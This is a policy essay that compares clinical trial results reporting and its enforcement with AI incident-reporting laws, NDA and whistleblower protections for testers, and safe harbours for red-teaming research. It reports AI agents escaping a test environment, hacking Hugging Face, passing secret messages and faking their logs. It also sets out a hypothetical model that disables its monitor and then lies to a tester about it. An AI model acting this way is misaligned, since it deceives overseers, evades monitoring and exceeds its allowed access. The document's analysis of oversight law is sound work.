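The choice of responsible party matters when a doctor has signed a contract that lets the company veto publication. If a covered trial ran today under a contract like the one Nancy Olivieri signed with Apotex, the doctors would still need the company's permission to publish an article, but the company would have to post the results. Stopping the trial early, as Apotex did, wouldn't remove this duty, because the results for patients already enrolled would still be due. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about terminated trials.

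The register would not have solved all of Olivieri's problems. She wanted to warn her patients while they were still taking the drug, but a sponsor may lawfully wait a year or two after a trial ends to report its results. She also disagreed with Apotex about what the data meant, and the register publishes the sponsor's entry without the doctor's objections to it.

### Before and after the law

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) used the same kind of FDA files to compare trials from before and after FDAAA. It covered all 37 new drugs the agency approved for neurological and psychiatric conditions from 2005 to 2014. Of the 142 trials testing whether these drugs worked, 101 were too early for the law to apply and 41 were subject to it.

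Registration rose from 64% of trials to 100%, and the share with results in the register rose from 10% to 100%. The second comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier trials, because ClinicalTrials.gov did not accept summary results until 2008. Journals published all 107 positive trials accurately in both periods, so any improvement had to come from the others:

| Trials that the FDA did not judge positive | Before FDAAA | Under FDAAA |
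|---|---|---|
| Published accurately | 12 | 5 |
| Published misleadingly | 7 | 1 |
| Unpublished | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 6 |

All six of the later disappointing trials were published, but six is a very small sample. If each still had the earlier 19-in-29 chance of publication, all six would have been published about 8% of the time. Zou and colleagues report much stronger evidence of a change (p = 0.002), but their method treated the later publication rate as exactly 100%, with no margin of error. Their separate test of the plainly negative trials is more convincing. The number published rose from 5 of 13 to 5 of 5, which would be fairly unlikely by chance.

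They also excluded "failed" trials, which usually means trials in which even an established drug did not beat the placebo. Companies have an excuse for not publishing these, so including them might have made the later record look worse. However, Turner and colleagues mention that the same research group found a similar fall in publication bias for heart and diabetes drugs.

In their 2022 follow-up, Turner and colleagues found a smaller improvement. They examined 30 trials, with 13,747 patients, of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had reported all 15 positive trials accurately. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were reported accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six were unpublished, and two appeared only in a joint article that presented their combined result as positive. The published results overstated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations,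 half as much as before. But the benefit was also smaller, so the overstatement was still about a fifth of the true figure.

Turner and colleagues list each trial's registration number, where it had one, and this makes a more direct comparison possible. These are the 15 trials that were not positive:

| | Published accurately | Published misleadingly | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 6 | 2 | 0 |
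| Not registered | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Registration may have led companies to publish their trials, but the intention to publish may also have led them to register, because journals wanted a registration number. Companies that meant to keep a trial unpublished had no such reason to register it. Five of the six unpublished trials also tested the same drug, vilazodone, so decisions about a single product could account for most of the pattern. Registration clearly did not prevent the two misleading results.

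The dates of the trials suggest that the change began before the law. De Vries and colleagues studied 105 antidepressant trials, most of which were also in Turner's study. Every unpublished negative trial had ended before 2004. All 25 trials that ended in 2004 or later were published, including nine negative ones, although the law required only 14 of the 25 to be registered.

FDAAA therefore can't explain all of the improvement in reporting. The journals announced their rule in 2004, and around the same time lawsuits and research papers were drawing attention to hidden antidepressant trials. After that, a company that hid a trial was much more likely to be caught. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major role, but accept that reporting might have improved substantially without them.

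None of these studies has a good comparison group. Trials of psychotherapy for depression might provide one, because FDAAA does not cover them. De Vries and colleagues cite a study in which 13 of 55 psychotherapy trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health (24%) were unpublished, and these had found much smaller benefits than the published ones. But that single figure does not show change over time. Researchers would need to follow psychotherapy and drug trials over the same years to separate the effect of the law from a general change in attitudes.

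### The heart trials

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart research trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

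Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because nearly all of them get published, so unpublished trials can't explain the fall. They suspect it happened because researchers could no longer choose their main measure after seeing the results. A heart trial may record deaths, strokes, blood pressure and the width of arteries. Before registration, researchers could look at all of these and lead with whichever had improved most. Once they had to declare the main measure in the register, a good result on another one no longer counted as success. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other measure. If researchers had been free to lead with it, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

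This explanation is plausible, but the dates fit it badly. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as preregistered if it entered the register before its results were published. On their list, 18 of the 25 later trials began before the register opened in 2000, so nobody could have registered them there before they started. Registering a trial halfway through might still commit researchers to a measure before they know the results, but the old protocols and funding applications may have done so too. Only one of those 18 trials found a benefit, so the fall in positive results also occurred among trials designed before the register existed.

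Ordinary heart care also improved, which left less room for a new treatment to make a difference. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the fall. Their study is better evidence of how much the freedom to choose an outcome measure could affect results than of what registration achieved.

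### Missing, late and exempt results

Many sponsors still miss the deadline. In April 2026 the FDA announced that no results had been submitted for 29.6% of the trials that were past their deadline and highly likely to fall under the law. On 30 March it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Some recipients may have already submitted results that had not yet passed the library's quality checks. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the agency did not say what period it had examined or separate drugs from devices, so it is hard to tell whether reporting is getting better or worse.

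An independent count from a year earlier, cited by Malički and colleagues, was a little more favourable. In April 2025, a public tracker run by the University of Oxford showed that 78% of 25,691 trials had reported results. The FDA also uses non-public information to decide which trials the law covers, which may explain part of the difference.

Results that do appear are often late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that results took more than a year to post on average. Some sponsors will have had a lawful extension. Reporting is better for studies that the FDA requires, or companies promise, when the agency approves a drug. According to July 2026 research described in RAPS's *Study*, companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned and had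 made the vast majority of the results public.

Compliance is also poor in Europe, where sponsors posted only 48% of results by the legal deadline, according to Pkhakadze (2026) in *Key Finding*. The European Medicines Agency is beginning to enforce the rules.

People disagree about why results are missing. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said in the April announcement that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" far too often. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, a post on an FDA law blog, Wicks and Clissold (2026) think most cases come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who should report. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial results to be public, agrees that universities seldom conceal results deliberately, but adds that reporting a failed treatment does little for an academic's career.

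The FDA did not publish a comparison that would settle this, such as one showing whether the overdue trials had worse results than the others. Carelessness would do less damage than concealment if it affected good and bad results equally. TranspariMED's point is a reason to doubt that it does, since a busy researcher is more likely to find time for a result worth announcing.

Most registered studies have no legal deadline for reporting results. ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024. Califf and colleagues estimate that the law covers fewer than 15% of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023. The rest include observational studies and many trials of surgery, diet or behaviour.

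Malički and colleagues looked at what happens to such studies at seven California universities. They found 1,091 trials that had finished collecting their main data between 2014 and 2017, and searched for results in the register, journals and conference abstracts. The law required results for only 92 of them, and the universities were responsible for only two of the 92 that were overdue. But of all 1,091 trials, 42% had no public results after two years and 19% still had none after five. Many were small, with a median of 50 participants, but those participants took the same kinds of risk as people in trials that the law covers.

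### When the register and the article disagree

Posted results let readers check a trial's journal article, and the two often differ. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared 94 phase 3 trials in leading journals with their entries in the register. The results for the main measure disagreed in 20 trials (21%), and in 19 of these both sources gave the same measure but different numbers. Reports of serious side effects disagreed in 24 trials and could not be compared in another 28 because of their formats.

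Altogether, 74% of the trials had at least one mismatch or item that could not be compared, not counting differences in how they reported race. Many of the differences were small, such as a slightly different average age, and some probably arose because researchers refined their analysis and forgot to update the register. Talebi and colleagues also point out that these trials had both an article in a top journal and posted results, so they were probably among the better-reported trials.

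A posted result also gets less attention than a favorable article. De Vries and colleagues found that other papers cited positive antidepressant trials about three times as often as negative ones, an average of 92 times compared with 32. Only four of the 77 published trials in their sample were unambiguously reported as showing that the drug did no better than placebo. A doctor who relies on abstracts and reference lists could still get much the same impression as in 2008.

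### Many reminders and no fines

Duchesnay's case shows how slowly the penalties work. The company ran a trial of Diclegis, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, in pregnant adolescents. It entered results in the library's system as recently as June 2022 but never completed the submission. The FDA sent its Pre-Notice nearly four years later, in March 2026, and a further letter in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The 2022 entry suggests that the company may have failed to finish the paperwork rather than tried to hide the results.

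Few sponsors reach even that stage. Wicks and Clissold report that by April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 Pre-Notices since 2013 and eight Notices of Noncompliance since 2021. At that rate, the FDA would need more than 150 years to send a Pre-Notice for each of the 3,000 trials in its March reminder. The October letters to Duchesnay and another company, Addex, appear to bring the number of Notices to ten.

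No one seems to have paid a fine. In July 2026, the penalty column on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page was empty for all eight Notices, and McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* reports that the agency had imposed no penalties.

Turner and colleagues overstated what sponsors owed when they wrote in 2022 that the government had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected. They took the figure from the Oxford tracker, which lists its total as the amount the government could have imposed. The daily penalty starts only 30 days after the FDA sends a Notice, so most overdue trials have never accrued any penalty.

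Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year and to fine parties that ignored a Notice. In February 2024, the FDA refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion (FDA, 2024), but it did make its Pre-Notices public, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

Califf and colleagues defend the agency's approach. They say that the FDA has to establish that the law covers a trial before it can act, that some sponsors no longer exist, and that the agency concentrates on trials with the greatest risk to patients or public health. They also say that its letters have been "very effective" for the trials that received them. The enforcement page gives this some support, since it lists a response letter for six of the eight Notices. But if letters work so well, the agency has a good reason to send more of them, and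 the 2,200 reminders of March 2026 were an easy way to start.

### The features that did the work

Sponsors have posted results for most covered trials even though the FDA has never fined anyone for failing to. The threat of a fine may have helped, particularly with companies that need the agency's approval for their next drug. Califf and colleagues say that companies report better than universities. But other parts of the system probably mattered more.

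Listing trials in advance made it possible to notice when one was missing. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses treatments for the country's health insurers, knew of 16 trials of the antidepressant reboxetine, with at least 4,600 patients. It could analyse data on only about 1,600 of those patients because Pfizer, the manufacturer, refused to provide the rest. IQWiG said publicly that it could reach no conclusion about the drug. After the refusal attracted wide publicity, Pfizer supplied most of the missing reports, and IQWiG found no proof of a benefit. IQWiG could press Pfizer for the data because it knew which trials existed, something outsiders seldom know about AI pilots and evaluations.

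If sponsors only have to register a trial, they can still say that an article is on its way. An early study cited by de Vries and colleagues found that only about half of the trials in ClinicalTrials.gov were published within two years of finishing. FDAAA set a deadline for reporting results, after which outsiders could call them overdue. It also separated reporting from journal publication, so sponsors could no longer blame missing results on slow editors or a lack of interest in negative findings.

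Naming one party responsible for reporting a trial's results gives the FDA someone to write to. Otherwise, in a trial with a sponsor, a contract research firm and doctors at 20 hospitals, each could assume that someone else would report. Wicks and Clissold describe cases where nobody clearly holds the duty, such as when the original sponsor has closed. The FDA can do little in such cases, whatever fines the law allows.

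Finally, outsiders could count overdue trials themselves. The Danish researchers who studied publication clauses had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, but anyone can look up an overdue trial. The Oxford tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists overdue trials by sponsor and was still being updated in November 2026. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science built it because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance. TranspariMED plans to request the names of the companies and universities that received the March reminders, check how many of the missing results they have since posted, and name those with results still missing.

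## What AI incident laws require and whom they protect

The first AI incident laws require developers to report certain failures to a government office, which keeps most of the details confidential, whereas US law requires drug trial sponsors to post their results publicly. California's AI incident law has applied since January 2026, New York's starts in January 2027, and the European Union has postponed part of its own. An early user who wants to speak despite an NDA usually has to rely on other laws, many of them written for employees.

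### California's SB 53

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
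- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

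Few of the failures that early users see would qualify as reportable incidents. Nathan Labenz warned OpenAI for more than a year that GPT-4 did not refuse to carry out spear phishing, but the company would not have had to report this, because the model was deceiving the target and not its developer. A chatbot that gives one patient dangerous advice would probably not qualify either.

The report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they face no penalty if they don't.

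The public cannot obtain the reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Cal OES must send the governor and legislature an anonymised annual summary that combines information from the reports. The first is due on 1 January 2027, and the official page for these summaries, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists none so far. If developers have reported only one or two incidents, Cal OES will struggle to describe them usefully without revealing which developers reported them.

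The number of reports does not seem to be public. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, asked whether any had arrived. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents but gave no number, according to a CalMatters transcript. Bauer-Kahan had said earlier that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

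SB 53 also gives the public more information when a large developer releases a new frontier model. The developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also describe and justify any redactions, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These summaries give outsiders part of the list of tests that they otherwise lack. But the developer does not have to disclose whether it had the right to approve the evaluators' reports.

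### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside the law

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this under SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could only have qualified under the deception category, which requires an incident to meet three conditions.

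The agents had to have deceived OpenAI. In July, the public could not tell whether they had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means to finish the task. The deception also had to happen outside a test designed to produce it. This condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and did not intend the agents to attack a real company. Finally, the incident had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet.

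Snow told the August hearing that the hack had not met the threshold. Later that month, the outside investigators to whom OpenAI had given access published their report. According to a summary by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the report found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes the first condition much easier to satisfy than when Snow spoke. The third is still debatable, although SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks.

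Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable, since trivial reports could overwhelm a small office. But to decide whether it has to report, a developer must already know whether its model was deceptive and what the incident implies about future disasters. Arnold and Llerena object that governments need reports to find out such things. The developer also makes the first judgement, and it has an interest in concluding that the law does not apply.

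*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In November, the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting but are not yet law (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

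The federal government may try to weaken SB 53 before California can strengthen it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), which still lists SB 53 as current law in November. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress would have to override the law, or a court would have to strike it down.

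### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has yet had to report anything under it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amendments brought the Act closer to California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

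New York's law and a similar one in Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's, so the Hugging Face breach would raise the same doubts in all three states. But New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. Reports go to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

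The New York department has broad powers to write rules, which may matter more than the shorter deadline. California's SB 53 lets Cal OES issue regulations only to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard. The New York department could at least clarify what developers must put in a report, though it is less clear whether it could widen a reporting trigger that the legislature wrote into the Act.

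Members of the public can also report incidents in New York, but they cannot sue a developer for breaking the Act, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher.

### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU AI Act sets separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to report a "serious incident" to the authority in the country where it happened.

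This trigger is much broader than California's. It covers a death, serious harm to even one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report the incident after learning of it, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

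In practice, the duty has barely started. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and high-risk obligations now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery, according to the European Parliament. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter and formally began to apply in August 2026. But the delayed sections contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see whom Article 73 could bind before December 2027.

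Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

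The Act does not give a number of days for these reports, but a voluntary code of practice does. Companies that sign it promise to file a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. The breach category explicitly includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights elsewhere. That category would fit the Hugging Face hack far better than anything in SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it only has to follow the Act's vaguer wording.

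| | California | New York | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | In practice, December 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers | Providers |
| Usual trigger | Death, injury or catastrophe, or deception with increased catastrophic risk | Same as California | Serious harm, even to one person | Serious incidents, which the code extends to serious security breaches |
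| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days | No fixed limit, but 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office |
| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summary | Nothing yet | No right to see reports | No right to see reports |

The AI Office does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act lets EU authorities share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. An American agency might therefore learn of an American model's failure from EU authorities without the American public finding out. By contrast, NHTSA publishes part of each crash report it receives from Tesla.

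### Which laws override an NDA

SB 53 directly limits NDAs, but only for some employees. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that stops a "covered employee" from disclosing a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's reporting and transparency rules. The employee may disclose these to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The law does not list the public or Cal OES, which receives the incident reports, among these recipients.

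The protections cover employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may not qualify. However, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

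Federal trade-secret law protects a wider group, including people who don't work for the developer. Under 18 USC 1833(b), an individual is immune from liability under trade-secret law for telling a government official or a lawyer about a trade secret in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But the immunity does not expressly cover breach of contract, so a developer could still sue over the NDA. A court might refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who had reported a crime, but a tester could not be sure of that beforehand.

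The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has a clearer rule. Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede an individual from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It covers both private and listed companies and protects customers as well as employees. In 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it voluntarily. SpaceXSI's standard terms for Grok customers make a similar distinction.

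The SEC rule would help a tester who knew that a developer had falsely told investors its model had passed a safety test. It does not cover a dangerous model if the developer has told investors the truth.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive goes furthest. It protects people who learn through work of a breach of certain EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. People who report to an authority are not liable for breaking an NDA if they reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach, and no contract can waive this protection. The Directive covers former staff, contractors, volunteers and unpaid trainees. It also covers people who learn of a breach at another organisation they deal with at work, so it should protect a hospital doctor who reports the hospital's AI supplier.

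In the following table, "yes" means the law can protect that person, but only if they report a kind of wrongdoing the law covers to a recipient the law allows.

| | SB 53's limit on contracts | US trade-secret immunity | SEC rule | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employees | Some safety staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contractors | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unpaid testers | No | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the testing counts as work-related |
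| Business customers' staff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private customers | No | Yes | Yes | Generally no |

The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from reviewing what they buy, and it expressly covers performance assessments. But it does not protect the disclosure of trade secrets, and it probably does not help someone testing a free, unreleased product. A company also cannot rely on it to discuss faults the way a hospital can rely on the federal rule on hospital software.

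Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI dangers to Congress, federal authorities or their own managers, even if no existing law has been broken. A company that retaliated could have to reinstate the person and pay double the lost wages, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 1792*. The bill was still in the Senate's health and labour committee when the summary was last updated in June 2026.

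*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports a letter from 22 groups supporting the bill and Grassley's argument that restrictive NDAs deter current and former employees from approaching the government. There is no sign that the committee has voted on it since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Even if it passed, it would not clearly protect unpaid testers or customers.

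### An unpaid tester in California

Suppose Ana tests an unreleased model for a large frontier developer. She gets early access but no pay, and her NDA covers the model's outputs and everything she learns about it. When she gives the model an ordinary programming task, it switches off the software the developer uses to monitor it, then tells her the monitoring is still running.

Ana can tell the developer, and she should do so in writing. If the failure is a critical safety incident, her message probably starts the 15-day limit, because that is when the developer discovers it. But the failure may well not qualify, because although the model deceived someone to avoid monitoring, a single programming task is weak evidence of an increased risk of catastrophe. If the developer had asked Ana to find out whether the model would disable its monitor, the exception for tests would also apply.

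She can also report it to the state through a Cal OES portal that takes confidential reports from developers and the public (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so it isn't required to read hers.

Ana can report through the portal, but SB 53 does not release her from her NDA, because she is not an employee. Trade-secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law, and on the first day there may be no violation to suspect. A model's bad behavior in testing is not in itself illegal, and the developer still has two weeks to report it. On day 16 Ana might reasonably suspect that the developer has missed the deadline, but she can't check because the reports are confidential.

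Her position is stronger if the developer publicly claims that the model has never evaded monitoring. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so she may have a violation to report. If the company has told investors the same thing, she can report it to the SEC, and the developer may not use the NDA to stop her. In either case, she would be wise to consult a lawyer first, and the immunity covers a confidential conversation for that purpose.

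None of these laws lets Ana warn another developer whose model might have the same fault. She can ask the first developer to pass on the warning, or hope that the state does. SB 53 allows Cal OES to send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention other AI companies.

She generally can't tell the public either, at least until the NDA expires or the developer releases her. The trade-secret immunity and the SEC rule protect reports to the authorities, but not posts on social media. If a journalist asked about the model, she would have to decline to answer, even if she had already reported it to Cal OES.

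### The same tester in the EU

If Ana does the same work in Berlin, she has a better chance of protection when she goes to a regulator. She can report to the AI Office without telling the developer first, using the confidential whistleblower channel it opened in November 2025. She probably qualifies for protection if she took part as a professional or as a member of an organised testing programme, because the Directive mentions volunteers. Someone who joined a public beta for fun would have a weaker claim.

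Ana also needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the developer has broken EU law or is very likely to, though she doesn't have to be right. The AI Act mostly excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, so a failure that the developer is still trying to fix may not involve any breach. She has a better case if the developer knows of the fault and plans to release the model without dealing with it. If she meets these conditions, the developer cannot make her pay damages for breaking the NDA, even if a contract she signed says otherwise.

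The Directive protects reports within an organisation, reports to authorities and disclosures to the public, but not a private warning to another developer. The AI Office could raise the problem with other companies, as far as its confidentiality rules allow.

Ana may be able to go public, but usually only after reporting to an authority and waiting. She is protected if the authority takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can skip the wait if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation, or the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach. An imminent danger would be hard to show for a model that nobody outside the test can use. It would be easier to show if the developer were already running the model on its own systems, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked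 Hugging Face.

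## Proposals for protected disclosure

Researchers have proposed several ways to protect testers like Ana where existing law does not. But the best-known proposal is meant for people who haven't signed an NDA and want to test a publicly available product.

### A safe harbour for research

Trying to jailbreak a model usually breaks the developer's terms of service, even if the person only wants to report a flaw. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company can then close the account or sue. It reports suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. In the one case it describes, an artist had shown that Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing pictures, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning.

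They withheld most of the other cases to protect the researchers involved. Much of their evidence comes from informal conversations with colleagues who had gone ahead with such research, so it leaves out researchers whom the terms deterred. It also doesn't show how often companies suspend researchers.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules, and would waive its terms of service for that purpose. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

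In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for ordinary security research, but both reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues believe the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that companies give up this right, because otherwise a company could withdraw protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

One proposal is to have universities or non-profits vet researchers and give them account access. Each institution would be responsible for any misuse by the people it approved. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. A company that didn't want to share control could instead run an appeals process with published criteria, a deadline and written reasons for each decision.

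One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do rather than who they say they are, so anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules loses it. That works well for lawsuits, where a court can review what happened, but less well for account suspensions, because a company that sees someone asking how to make a nerve agent has to decide immediately whether to cut them off. Vetting would help, but it would exclude talented amateurs with no institution behind them, and Longpre and colleagues concede that companies might accept only a few friendly partners.

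The proposal also does little for people who have signed an NDA, because the company would waive only its terms of service, and red teamers and bounty participants sign a separate contract. A company cannot promise that prosecutors will not pursue a researcher.

### Who has adopted it

OpenAI was the first to act, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues found the scope of those phrases ambiguous. Anthropic's safe harbour still covers only research within the rules of its security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks.

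A 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, still listed the lack of legal protection for outside evaluators as one of three main obstacles to fixing AI flaws. Some of the same researchers had also proposed such protection to policymakers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) noted that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research.

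In January 2026, HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounties, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does. They can display a banner on their HackerOne profile to show this. A common text should save researchers from interpreting a different promise from every company. It is unclear how many AI developers have adopted the safe harbour.

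### The copyright exemption

Researchers also asked the US government for protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law, forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In 2023, a petitioner requested one for research on whether AI systems are trustworthy. It would have covered tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output (Law360, *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*).

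The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these requests, had supported an exemption and believed academics who described a "chilling effect" on their work, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2024). But the Register of Copyrights concluded that an exemption would not help. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) attributes the researchers' difficulties to the companies' control over their own platforms. In support, it quotes Longpre and colleagues, who had written that legal protection alone would not prevent account suspensions.

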